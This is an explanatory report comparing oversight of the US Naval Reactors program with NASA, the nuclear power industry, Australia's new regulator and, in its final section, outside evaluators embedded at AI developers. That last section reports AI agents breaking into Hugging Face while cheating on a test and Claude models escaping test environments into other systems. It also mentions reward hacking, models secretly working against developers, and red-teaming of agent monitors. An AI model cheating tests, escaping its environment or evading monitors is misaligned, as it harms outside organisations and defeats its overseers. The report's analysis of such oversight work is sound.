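Congress, its auditors, environmental agencies and civilian reactor experts examine parts of Naval Reactors' work. But none of them licenses its reactors, and no outside regulator can order one shut down. Naval Reactors also decides much of what the public may learn about its reactors, so it controls some of the evidence that outsiders need to judge it.

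### What the rules keep secret

Two overlapping sets of rules keep information about naval reactors secret. The first comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category called Restricted Data for information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. The government long ago declassified most of what civilian power plants need but has released far less about naval reactors.

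The second category, naval nuclear propulsion information, covers the design, testing, operation, maintenance and repair of the ships' plants, as well as training and administration. Some of this information is unclassified, but publishing it can still violate the Atomic Energy Act or the export rules. A journalist may therefore be unable to get even an unclassified drawing of a pump.

GAO (1991) reviewed the program's laboratories and training reactors and found two document markings in general use. Staff had to track documents marked "confidential restricted data" and store them in secured containers. They could use an ordinary locked cabinet for documents marked NOFORN, which foreign governments may not see without Naval Reactors' approval. They couldn't release either kind to the public.

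Naval Reactors' deputy director told GAO that the secrecy protects the Navy's technical lead, limits the spread of nuclear technology, and helps the ships enter foreign ports. The third reason is the least convincing, because a host government would presumably feel safer if it could see more. But the Navy could hardly share designs with the dozens of countries its ships visit and still protect its lead.

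The director sets the classification rules, and no laboratory or shipyard may make local exceptions. The National Nuclear Security Administration's 2004 web page *Office of Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* lists classification and public information among the matters the office oversees. The office that sets a safety rule and investigates a breach of it can therefore also decide whether the public may read the findings.

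### What the public can see

| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor design | General descriptions and the expected life of some cores | Detailed designs, including many safety systems |
| Discharges | Yearly totals and harbor samples | Figures for each ship |
| Radiation doses and injuries | Yearly totals, averages and rates | Individual workers' records |
| Equipment faults and operating mistakes | Occasional summaries | Most detailed incident reports |
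| Radioactive waste | Yearly volume and radioactivity for each shipyard area | Totals that include used fuel and classified parts |

The discharge figures are the easiest to check because anyone can take a sample from a harbor. Mueller and colleagues publish the Navy's results and maps of its sampling locations. In 2025 the Navy tested 1,306 sediment samples from 11 areas and found no detectable cobalt-60, the main radioactive metal that would come from a ship's reactor. For samples with no detectable cobalt-60, their report gives the smallest amount the test could have detected, so a state laboratory could repeat the work and compare results.

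Outsiders can't repeat an incident investigation in the same way. If a crew mishandles a cooling pump and nothing leaks, harbor mud will show no trace of the mistake. The public can therefore check what leaves a reactor plant much better than what happens inside it.

### Regulators without jurisdiction

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't license naval reactors, and Congress has also kept them outside the jurisdiction of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress created the Board in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's weapons sites, where decades of secret work had left serious contamination. The definition of the facilities it covers, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, excludes "any facility or activity covered by Executive Order No. 12344", the order that sets out the director's powers.

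Because of the exclusion, the Board has no authority over the Naval Reactors Facility at Idaho National Laboratory, where workers handle the Navy's used fuel, although the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Defense Nuclear Sites* lists the laboratory. The 1988 law also required the Board to study whether certain excluded Energy Department facilities should have independent outside oversight. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the study was to cover facilities that do no defense work, which a separate clause excludes. Congress didn't require a similar study of naval reactors.

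Including Naval Reactors in the Board's remit would have given a permanent outside staff a reason to ask questions and, where possible, publish the answers. It wouldn't have taken any decision away from the director, because the Board can only advise the President and the Secretary of Energy.

Ordinary workplace law is also limited because, as Mueller and colleagues explain, federal rules exempt equipment and operations unique to the military. For example, a handrail that would satisfy a civilian inspector may not fit in a submarine's engine room. Navy safety rules apply to that equipment instead.

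### What outside reviewers can see

| Reviewer | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Budgets, testimony and classified briefings | Few members or staff are reactor engineers |
| GAO | Whatever a review requires, including classified files | It reviews one subject at a time and can only recommend |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and states | Water, air, soil and chemical waste | They don't judge reactor design or operation |
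| NRC and its advisory committee | Designs that Naval Reactors sends them | They review at its request |

Congress has the most power, since it can cut the program's budget or change the law, but its public hearings tend to be about ships and money. *Testimony* (Caldwell, 2021), given to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, covered carrier construction, new submarines, the refueling of a training reactor and a building for used fuel. Those projects matter for safety too, but while a senator can tell from the schedule whether a submarine is late, it would take an engineer with a clearance to check whether its reactor has enough spare cooling.

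Environmental agencies can be more intrusive. At the time of GAO's review, New York State was making surprise inspections at the Knolls laboratory and the Kesselring training site, where its staff tested the water leaving the property. In July 1990 Pennsylvania cited the Bettis laboratory for polluting groundwater. The pollution came from old disposal practices rather than current work, but the citation shows that a state could act against part of the program without its director's permission.

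This kind of checking has declined in the harbors. EPA once ran detailed radiological surveys around the shipyards and bases, and its findings agreed with the Navy's. Its most recent survey reports, on New London and Hampton Roads, came out in 2005. Some states still take samples. Washington's latest survey runs to July 2025, but the state did it jointly with the Puget Sound shipyard. An Energy Department laboratory also checks samples from every monitored harbor each year. This should catch errors in the Navy's measurements, although Naval Reactors is itself partly an Energy Department office.

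The most technical outside advice comes from NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of reactor experts. The committee or the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff reviewed the early prototype designs, and NRC has reviewed many later changes. In one case, NRC was concerned that a prototype might release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications. In another, a prototype in Idaho didn't directly meet civilian siting rules, but NRC accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate.

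The committee also reviewed the reactor plant of the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. In a letter to the director, the committee's chairman thanked Naval Reactors for sponsoring visits to an operating carrier and to the shipyard building *Ford* (Armijo 2012). Armijo (2013) describes watching control room drills on another carrier. The members evidently got good access. But in the 2012 letter the chairman expected another year of work on the design, and the ship was already under construction. By then, any advice that required a major change to the reactor would have been expensive to follow.

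NRC has more influence over used fuel. In 1999 the Navy asked it to review a method for showing that buried naval fuel couldn't restart a chain reaction. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation Report for the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Addendum* (2001) gave the staff's findings about 18 months later. The planned burial site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada needed an NRC license, so the Navy had to satisfy a regulator that could refuse the license.

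### GAO's 1991 review

Outside safety reviews of the program have tended to follow complaints from people who worked there. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at the Windsor, Connecticut, training site, including claims of leaking valves and exposure to asbestos dust. In 1989, new allegations about the Knolls laboratory led Representative Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee, to ask GAO for a much broader review.

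GAO's team worked from January 1990 to February 1991 and had full access to the program's information. It wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors and invited them to contact its Albany office after hours or on weekends. Its nuclear engineer studied the prototype designs in detail. The team took 57 air samples for asbestos, checked the radiation records of 153 workers, and measured radiation in places where employees said they had seen contamination.

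GAO found "no basis for allegations that unsafe conditions exist" and made no recommendations. NRC health physicists told GAO's team that the laboratories checked workers for radiation inside the body more extensively than most commercial plants did. At a hearing in April 1991, GAO's witness, who had often testified about the Energy Department's failures, said it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE".

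The Gray Book doesn't define a significant accident. GAO defined it as one that damages the fuel and found that none had happened at the nine prototypes. But those prototypes had run for only 247 reactor-years in total, a small part of the Navy's experience, and the review didn't cover ships or shipyards.

The review did find problems. The worst was at Kesselring in 1986, when sailors removing asbestos over three months were exposed to more of it than federal standards allowed. A board of five Naval Reactors representatives blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. The laboratories had also buried chemical waste on their land for decades. At Bettis, groundwater contained more of a degreasing solvent than drinking water rules would permit, although nobody nearby was drinking it.

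GAO's figures also show how much the program depended on checking itself. From 1988 to 1990, Naval Reactors' field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work at the laboratories and prototypes. Over most of the same period, EPA and the states made about 40 inspections, which dealt mainly with pollution. The field offices therefore audited these sites nearly 20 times as often as outside agencies inspected them.

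The GAO review is still the best public evidence that cleared outsiders could examine the program and find it sound. But it is 35 years old, and the Knolls and Bettis laboratories have changed contractors since then.

### Does secrecy hide mistakes?

Critics argue that Naval Reactors certifies its own record and can use secrecy to keep its mistakes from the public. GAO looked for evidence of this and, among thousands of classified documents, picked out 11 that didn't seem to need classification. Naval Reactors' own classifiers agreed that six weren't classified and lowered the classification level of two more. One of the 11 described a crane that high winds had pushed 10 feet along its tracks, and another described a worker who got a mild shock from a vending machine.

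These things were silly to classify, but none of them was a scandal. GAO also found unclassified documents describing asbestos problems, chemical spills and radioactive contamination, and reasoned that an office trying to hide such problems would have classified them. It concluded that Naval Reactors was overcautious rather than deceptive, but thought the secrecy had contributed to public mistrust, especially around Knolls.

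This is fairly good evidence against a deliberate cover-up, but the documents weren't a random sample, and GAO judged them by Naval Reactors' own classification rules. If those rules classified too much about reactor faults, a document could pass GAO's review even though its classification kept an embarrassing fault secret. The public could then lose sight of a mistake even if no one at headquarters meant to hide it.

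Defenders reply that cleared experts can see far more than the public could. When NRC's engineers reviewed the prototype, for example, they found a problem that most residents of a nearby town couldn't have found even with the drawings, and Naval Reactors acted on their concern. This is a strong argument for cleared reviewers, but it would be stronger if they could choose what to review, because an office that invites its reviewers can leave out the design it is least sure of.

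The other defense of secrecy is that it makes people more candid. The prototypes' 12,000 incident reports average about 49 a year for each reactor. Contractors might well report fewer minor problems, such as loose wires, if a local newspaper could cover each one as a nuclear incident.

Reports don't have to be classified to be candid, though. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. Commercial nuclear plants must report significant events to NRC, which usually makes the reports public and names the plant. Those plants report fewer minor faults to NRC than the prototypes reported to Naval Reactors, so full publication might discourage some reporting. Naval Reactors could still publish more summaries of old incidents without revealing a reactor design.

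People also hide mistakes for reasons unrelated to the press. The sailors who faked water tests on USS *Hampton* and the instructors who shared exam answers in Charleston worked in a secret program. They had more to fear from their superiors, who were cleared to know everything, than from the press.

### The Soviet submarine program

The Soviet navy ran its reactors in even greater secrecy, and its record was much worse. These three accidents are among the best known.

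| Submarine | Date | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-19 | July 1961 | A cooling system leak at sea, with no backup cooling | 8 within weeks |
| K-27 | May 1968 | Impurities blocked the liquid-metal coolant, and part of the core overheated | 9 |
| K-431 | August 1985 | Control rods rose too far during refueling | 10 |

On K-19, the crew welded together a makeshift cooling line in intense radiation. They saved the submarine, but eight men who had worked in or near the reactor compartment died. Others died later, and accounts differ on how many of those later deaths were due to radiation.

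Workers at a shipyard near Vladivostok had refueled a reactor on the submarine K-431 but found that its lid didn't seal, so they lifted the lid again with the control rods still attached. By the usual account, the wake of a passing boat rocked the crane ship and pulled the rods higher. The chain reaction surged and the reactor exploded, much as the Army's SL-1 had done in 1961.

The Soviet navy had already had a similar accident in 1965, when workers refueling the submarine K-11 at Severodvinsk, on the other side of the country, also raised a reactor lid and started an uncontrolled chain reaction. Secrecy may have kept the lesson from reaching the Pacific yards, or managers there may have known it and cut corners anyway.

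These accidents show that secrecy alone doesn't make reactors safe, since the Soviet program was secret too. Something that the Soviet program lacked or had less of must have protected American crews. Soviet designers were rushing to catch up, early Soviet submarines left the yards with serious defects, and the navy accepted risks that Rickover would probably have refused. Naval Reactors also shares fault reports among its sites, which matters because hiding a mistake from the next crew is much more dangerous than hiding it from foreign governments.

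The comparison can't show whether secrecy has made American reactors safer or less safe. The two navies differed in too many other ways, and no country has run a large nuclear fleet in the open. Naval Reactors may have succeeded because secrecy let its people speak freely, or it may have succeeded despite secrecy and might have fixed some problems sooner under public pressure.

We also can't be sure that we know about every accident. The Soviet government kept K-19's accident from the public for almost 30 years. Even a government that answers to a parliament can take years to disclose damage that hurts nobody. In January 2012, operators of a British naval test reactor in Scotland detected radioactivity that had leaked into its cooling water through a tiny breach in the metal around the fuel. The government did not tell Parliament until March 2014.

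## What happened when others borrowed the model?

NASA, the American nuclear power industry and Australia have all borrowed from Naval Reactors. NASA tried to give its engineers authority over safety requirements, so that program managers couldn't override them. Electric utilities hired many veterans of the naval program and created a private organization to inspect their plants. Australia is preparing to operate nuclear-powered submarines and has set up a separate safety regulator, which the American program has never had.

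### NASA and the *Columbia* accident

NASA began comparing itself with the submarine Navy in August 2002. The first report of this NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, NASA (2002), covered the Navy's SUBSAFE program. Six weeks after it came out, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. NASA paused the exchange until April, then finished its study of Naval Reactors in July 2003.

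Naval Reactors seldom allowed exceptions to its safety requirements, while NASA treated its own more like goals, and program managers signed waivers when a design fell short. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 possible component failures that could destroy a shuttle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them and hadn't reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

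NASA's engineers also had less power. On the board that approved changes to the shuttle, the directors of engineering and safety could advise the program manager but had no veto. By contrast, when a shipyard tests a new submarine's reactor plant, a joint group must agree unanimously on the test documents. Its members come from the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the Naval Reactors field office, and any of them can stop an unsafe operation, according to NASA.

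During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show the danger to the shuttle without the pictures that might have proved it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof.

The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. In its view, all three kept the experts in charge of technical requirements separate from the managers who had to meet budgets and schedules. It recommended a similar authority for the shuttle, funded directly by NASA headquarters. The authority would set technical standards, have the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and confirm that each shuttle was ready to launch.

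This arrangement is closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors. The Navy's head of ship design, Sullivan (2003), controlled SUBSAFE's technical requirements, while other officers managed submarine construction. At Naval Reactors, specialists and project officers answer to the same director. NASA's team thought Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE.

If so, organizational structure can't explain why Naval Reactors had the better record. The exchange team noted that naval reactors are designed so that most faults develop slowly, while a shuttle crew might have almost no time to respond. The Navy also had thousands of reactor-years of experience to learn from, compared with about three years in orbit for the shuttles.

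The board wasn't a fully independent judge of the Navy's methods. Its executive secretary, Theron Bradley, had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and five more people from the program were on its support team, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's catalog entry *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*. They knew how Naval Reactors worked, but they were also likely to admire it.

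The Aerospace Corporation is a useful comparison because it checks launches but doesn't run them. It had 2,200 technical staff and issued a formal letter when it judged a rocket ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches that Aerospace had checked, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets and customers differed, so Aerospace's work may explain only part of the gap.

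### NASA's technical authority

NASA first carried out the board's recommendation by giving individual engineers "warrants," each covering one system, such as the orbiter, or one technical field. These engineers set requirements, approved exceptions and drew their funding from a common pool. On questions of human safety they had the same rank as program managers, and either side could appeal to headquarters. A staff list published by SpaceNews shows Bradley as NASA's chief engineer and Walter Cantrell, an admiral who had briefed the *Columbia* board on SUBSAFE, as head of the new authority.

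The warrants lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centers. Engineers there kept a separate chain of command, but it ran through center directors who had many other responsibilities. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were safe, and the program manager certified that the program had met them. Safety staff then checked the manager's claim.

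Griffin may have been right that a department would have more expertise than one person with a warrant. But he could redesign the system by changing NASA's policies because, unlike Naval Reactors, it was not protected by law.

The revised system faced a hard test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin decided to launch, and the two men accepted his decision because the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well.

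NASA handled objections better in 2006 than in 2003, when engineers' worries never reached the senior managers running the mission. In 2006 the objections went to the top, and everyone knew about them. But the shuttle flew even though two senior officials had said no, so NASA had been more successful at copying the right to object than at giving officials the power to stop a launch.

NASA lost two crews in the first 113 shuttle flights and none in the 22 flights after *Columbia*. If the danger had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (111/113)^22, or about two in three. The later record is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked.

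NASA kept technical authority after the shuttle program ended. It applies the system to every space flight program and divides the authority among engineering, safety and health officials, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. Its governance policy still includes technical authority (NASA, 2023). The agency reviewed the system internally in 2018, and it has also signed an agreement with the Navy to take part in each other's audits, SpaceNews reported.

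The system now has a staffing problem. NASA's outside safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in its 2025 annual report, according to NASA's summary. The panel wants technical authority to have enough resources and be free from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. Budget cuts are expected to leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, while the agency buys more of its flights as a commercial service.

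Similarly, before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave most shuttle operations to a single contractor in 1996, then lost many of the experienced engineers who could check the contractor's work. An engineer with full authority to refuse a waiver may still not know enough about a company's design to see that it needs one.

In a more recent example, the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule malfunctioned on the way to the space station in 2024, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. The agency later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*). NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. It evidently still faced the pressure that the *Columbia* board had worried about, although it made the cautious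 choice about the crew's return.

### How the nuclear industry came to inspect itself

The American nuclear power industry is the closest of the three cases to frontier AI, because private companies agreed to let a shared organization judge their work. They did so after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. A valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the cooling water. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

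Rickover testified to Congress that May about how his program selected and trained its operators. He also urged the utilities to form a central technical organization, because few of them had enough experts of their own. The presidential commission on the accident wanted the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

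INPO's first chief executive was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of *Nautilus* (Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018)). By about 1990, INPO employed 65 people from Rickover's program, including more than 20 who had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser. They held nine of its top 11 jobs, according to a letter by Zack Pate, who worked for Rickover and later ran INPO (Pate 2015).

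Navy veterans also worked at the plants. Pate had visited every nuclear plant in the country by the early 1990s and found that more than half of the control room operators at some had come from the Navy. More than a dozen retired admirals had joined utilities by the mid-1990s. INPO's reviewers and the people they reviewed had often learned the same habits, which probably made harsh criticism easier to accept.

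These ties also gave INPO unusual access to government. In 1989 the Energy Department ordered INPO to stop planning an international version of itself, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Pate reached Energy Secretary James Watkins at home on a Saturday. Watkins was the admiral who had helped draft the 1982 order protecting Naval Reactors. By Monday morning Pate had a letter withdrawing the instruction.

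Pate tells this story as an example of Rickover's good influence. The association proved valuable, but it is uncomfortable that a private body could reverse a government decision over a weekend partly because its head and the secretary had once held the same job under Rickover. Two other admirals from the program chaired the NRC in succession. If overseers all have the same background, they may all miss the same problem.

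### Confidential reviews and peer pressure

INPO sends a team, including experienced people from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. The team spends around two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews and compares their work with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the law. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO gives its report to the utility and keeps it confidential, though NRC inspectors can read it at the plant. A group founded by Ralph Nader sued for some of the safety reports that INPO had shared with the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them. INPO argues, much as Naval Reactors does, that people speak more frankly in private.

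INPO has shown chief executives one another's ratings at their annual meeting, where the head of a badly run utility had to sit among colleagues who knew that his plant could damage the whole industry. This appealed to executives' pride as well as their self-interest, and made it hard for them to claim that nobody had told them about a problem at one of their plants.

Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

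Devanney also argues that the utilities founded INPO because federal law made them insure one another against claims from the public, but this is probably only part of the explanation. In 1979, each reactor's owner would have owed at most $5 million after an accident at someone else's plant, a small sum compared with the cost of the reactor. The utilities had more to fear from a second accident that turned the public and the government against nuclear power altogether.

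INPO copied some of Naval Reactors' methods closely. It watches people work, investigates small failures and warns other plants about them. It also accredits the industry's training programs, and the NRC largely relies on that accreditation. INPO's 2004 *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* starts with a rule Rickover would have endorsed, that everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety.

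But INPO doesn't design reactors, approve departures from specifications or keep permanent representatives at the plants, though the NRC has resident inspectors there. INPO also can't fine a utility or shut down a reactor, so it depends on the NRC when persuasion fails.

The model failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly warned the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the shutdown was costing the company money every day.

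### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved after 1979. They ran at less than 60 percent of their capacity around 1980 and at about 90 percent from 2000 on. At a typical plant, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year to less than one.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees treats this transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation. Pate gives much of the credit to Rickover's veterans and says the American industry went from among the worst performers in the world to among the best. He is praising an organization he ran, but the figures did improve.

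It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because other things also changed. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities rebuilt control rooms and bought realistic simulators for training. Later, companies that specialized in nuclear power bought many of the plants, and competition in electricity markets rewarded them for keeping reactors running. INPO probably deserves considerable credit for spreading lessons among plants, since no other organization had the same access and trust.

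The system had a serious failure in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The owner had put off a proper inspection, and the NRC had agreed to let the plant run several more weeks before the inspection. Shortly before the discovery, the plant had earned the best possible score on all 17 of the NRC's performance indicators.

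INPO's reviewers also missed the corrosion. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment*, a set of teaching notes, says nobody had realized this type of corrosion was possible. But the acid deposits were visible for years, and a more suspicious reviewer might have asked what was under them. Although INPO and the NRC were separate organizations, both trusted a plant that looked well run.

The nuclear power industry's structure also limits how far the lesson applies elsewhere. Most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company didn't lose customers by helping a distant plant fix its pumps. The nuclear utilities also all needed a federal license already. Offshore oil companies, which compete more directly, were slower to copy the idea. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill recommended a safety institute modeled partly on INPO and independent of the American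 Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobbying group, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety through the American Petroleum Institute.

### Australia's separate regulator

Australia is acquiring the technology itself. Under AUKUS, a security partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy at least three Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s. It will then build a new class with Britain, and the first Australian-built boat is due in the early 2040s. The reactors will arrive as sealed units that Australia won't have to refuel.

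Australia has copied the training most directly. Its officers have been graduating from the US Navy's Nuclear Power School since 2023, and its sailors serve on American submarines. Australian shipyard workers have gone to Pearl Harbor to learn nuclear maintenance. The country has only one research reactor and no nuclear power plants, so it couldn't produce enough experts on its own in time.

Australia has organized safety differently, though. The Australian Submarine Agency manages the program, and the Royal Australian Navy will operate the boats. A 2024 law created the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator, which licenses nuclear work connected with the submarines, inspects it, and can take action against anyone who breaks the license conditions. In the United States, Naval Reactors does all of this itself. Britain, which has separate regulators for its naval nuclear program, is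 a closer model.

The Australian regulator is outside the military chain of command, but it answers to the defense minister, who is also responsible for getting the submarines and can direct the regulator in some national security cases. The regulator is more separate from the program it oversees than in the American system, but less so than in civilian nuclear power. Critics wanted it to report to a different minister, as the civilian radiation regulator does.

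There is very little evidence yet about how well this works. Australia's regulator opened in November 2025, and in late 2026 the country still has no nuclear-powered submarine of its own. American and British boats are due to start rotating through a base in Western Australia in 2027. The first test may come when the regulator wants to delay work that all three navies need finished. The regulator will also have to judge reactors whose design secrets belong to Australia's allies, so it may depend heavily on Naval Reactors for technical answers.

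### What survived the move

| Feature of Naval Reactors | NASA | American utilities | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Weakened by staff losses | Yes, many from the Navy | Still in training |
| Learning from small failures | Partly | Yes | Too early to judge |
| Power to stop work | Engineers can object, but the administrator decides | Left to the NRC | Yes, through licenses |
| One office for design, purchasing and safety | No | No | No, by choice |

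Training and habits transferred best, mainly because people took them to new jobs. INPO could hire a submarine captain who already knew how to run a critique and expected bad news. NASA borrowed more of the Navy's formal structure and fewer of its people, and had more trouble making the structure work.

Authority was much harder to copy, because someone else had to give it up. NASA's administrators still made the final decision on launches, and the utilities kept control of their plants. Neither borrower copied the director's long term or the law that protects the position.

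INPO did well without that authority, but the NRC backed it and its members believed that one bad plant could ruin them all. A new industry that wanted to copy INPO would need substitutes for both.

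## What oversight inside AI developers exists or has been proposed?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside experts work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's systems and staff, while earlier evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. The federal government also examines some models before release. But none of these outsiders has the authority to stop work, as a Naval Reactors representative at a shipyard does when something looks unsafe.

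In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. The companies were responding to security incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

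On September 29, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In the voluntary accord, President Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". As of October, nobody had settled who would pay these auditors, what they could see or whom they would report to, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. A company could therefore keep its promise by working with a lenient auditor.

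By late November, the main arrangements in the United States looked like this:

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, at close to employee level | Nothing, but it can publish | Six specialist researchers |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and employees | Nothing | Specialist researchers |
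| Auditors under the accord | Whatever each company agrees to | Nothing | Depends on whom the company hires |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Models that developers volunteer, for up to 30 days | Nothing, under the current order | Probably strong on hacking |
| Commerce Department testing center | Models that developers share | Nothing | Technical staff, but no permanent head |
| Super Intelligence Force | Government reporting on AI incidents | Nothing itself | Led by senior officials |

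### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

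In October Anthropic gave a stronger role to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

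METR will publish its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only one on the highest. Accenture must therefore have less access, although Anthropic had said that its embedded evaluators would see about as much as an employee. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, review narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

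METR had already shown that it would criticize Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and how the questions were divided up. Two months earlier, according to METR's list of its work, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses.

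In this respect METR is more open than a Naval Reactors field office, whose letters to the director stay inside the program. But Anthropic can still keep the evidence behind a finding secret. METR recently studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. It disclosed that the published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the research down. Readers therefore can't fully check METR's conclusion, much as the public can't check an investigation of a naval reactor.

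Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will struggle even to read everything an employee can (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Other overseers have used more people, which supports his objection. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups, and in 2003 Naval Reactors had about 70 representatives at each of its two main laboratories. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

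### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. They will mainly study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and the safeguards meant to catch a model that doesn't.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, and OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
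| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, but it can also teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR's assignment is therefore a sensible place to look for problems.

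According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them has the job of checking whether the company follows its safety commitments.

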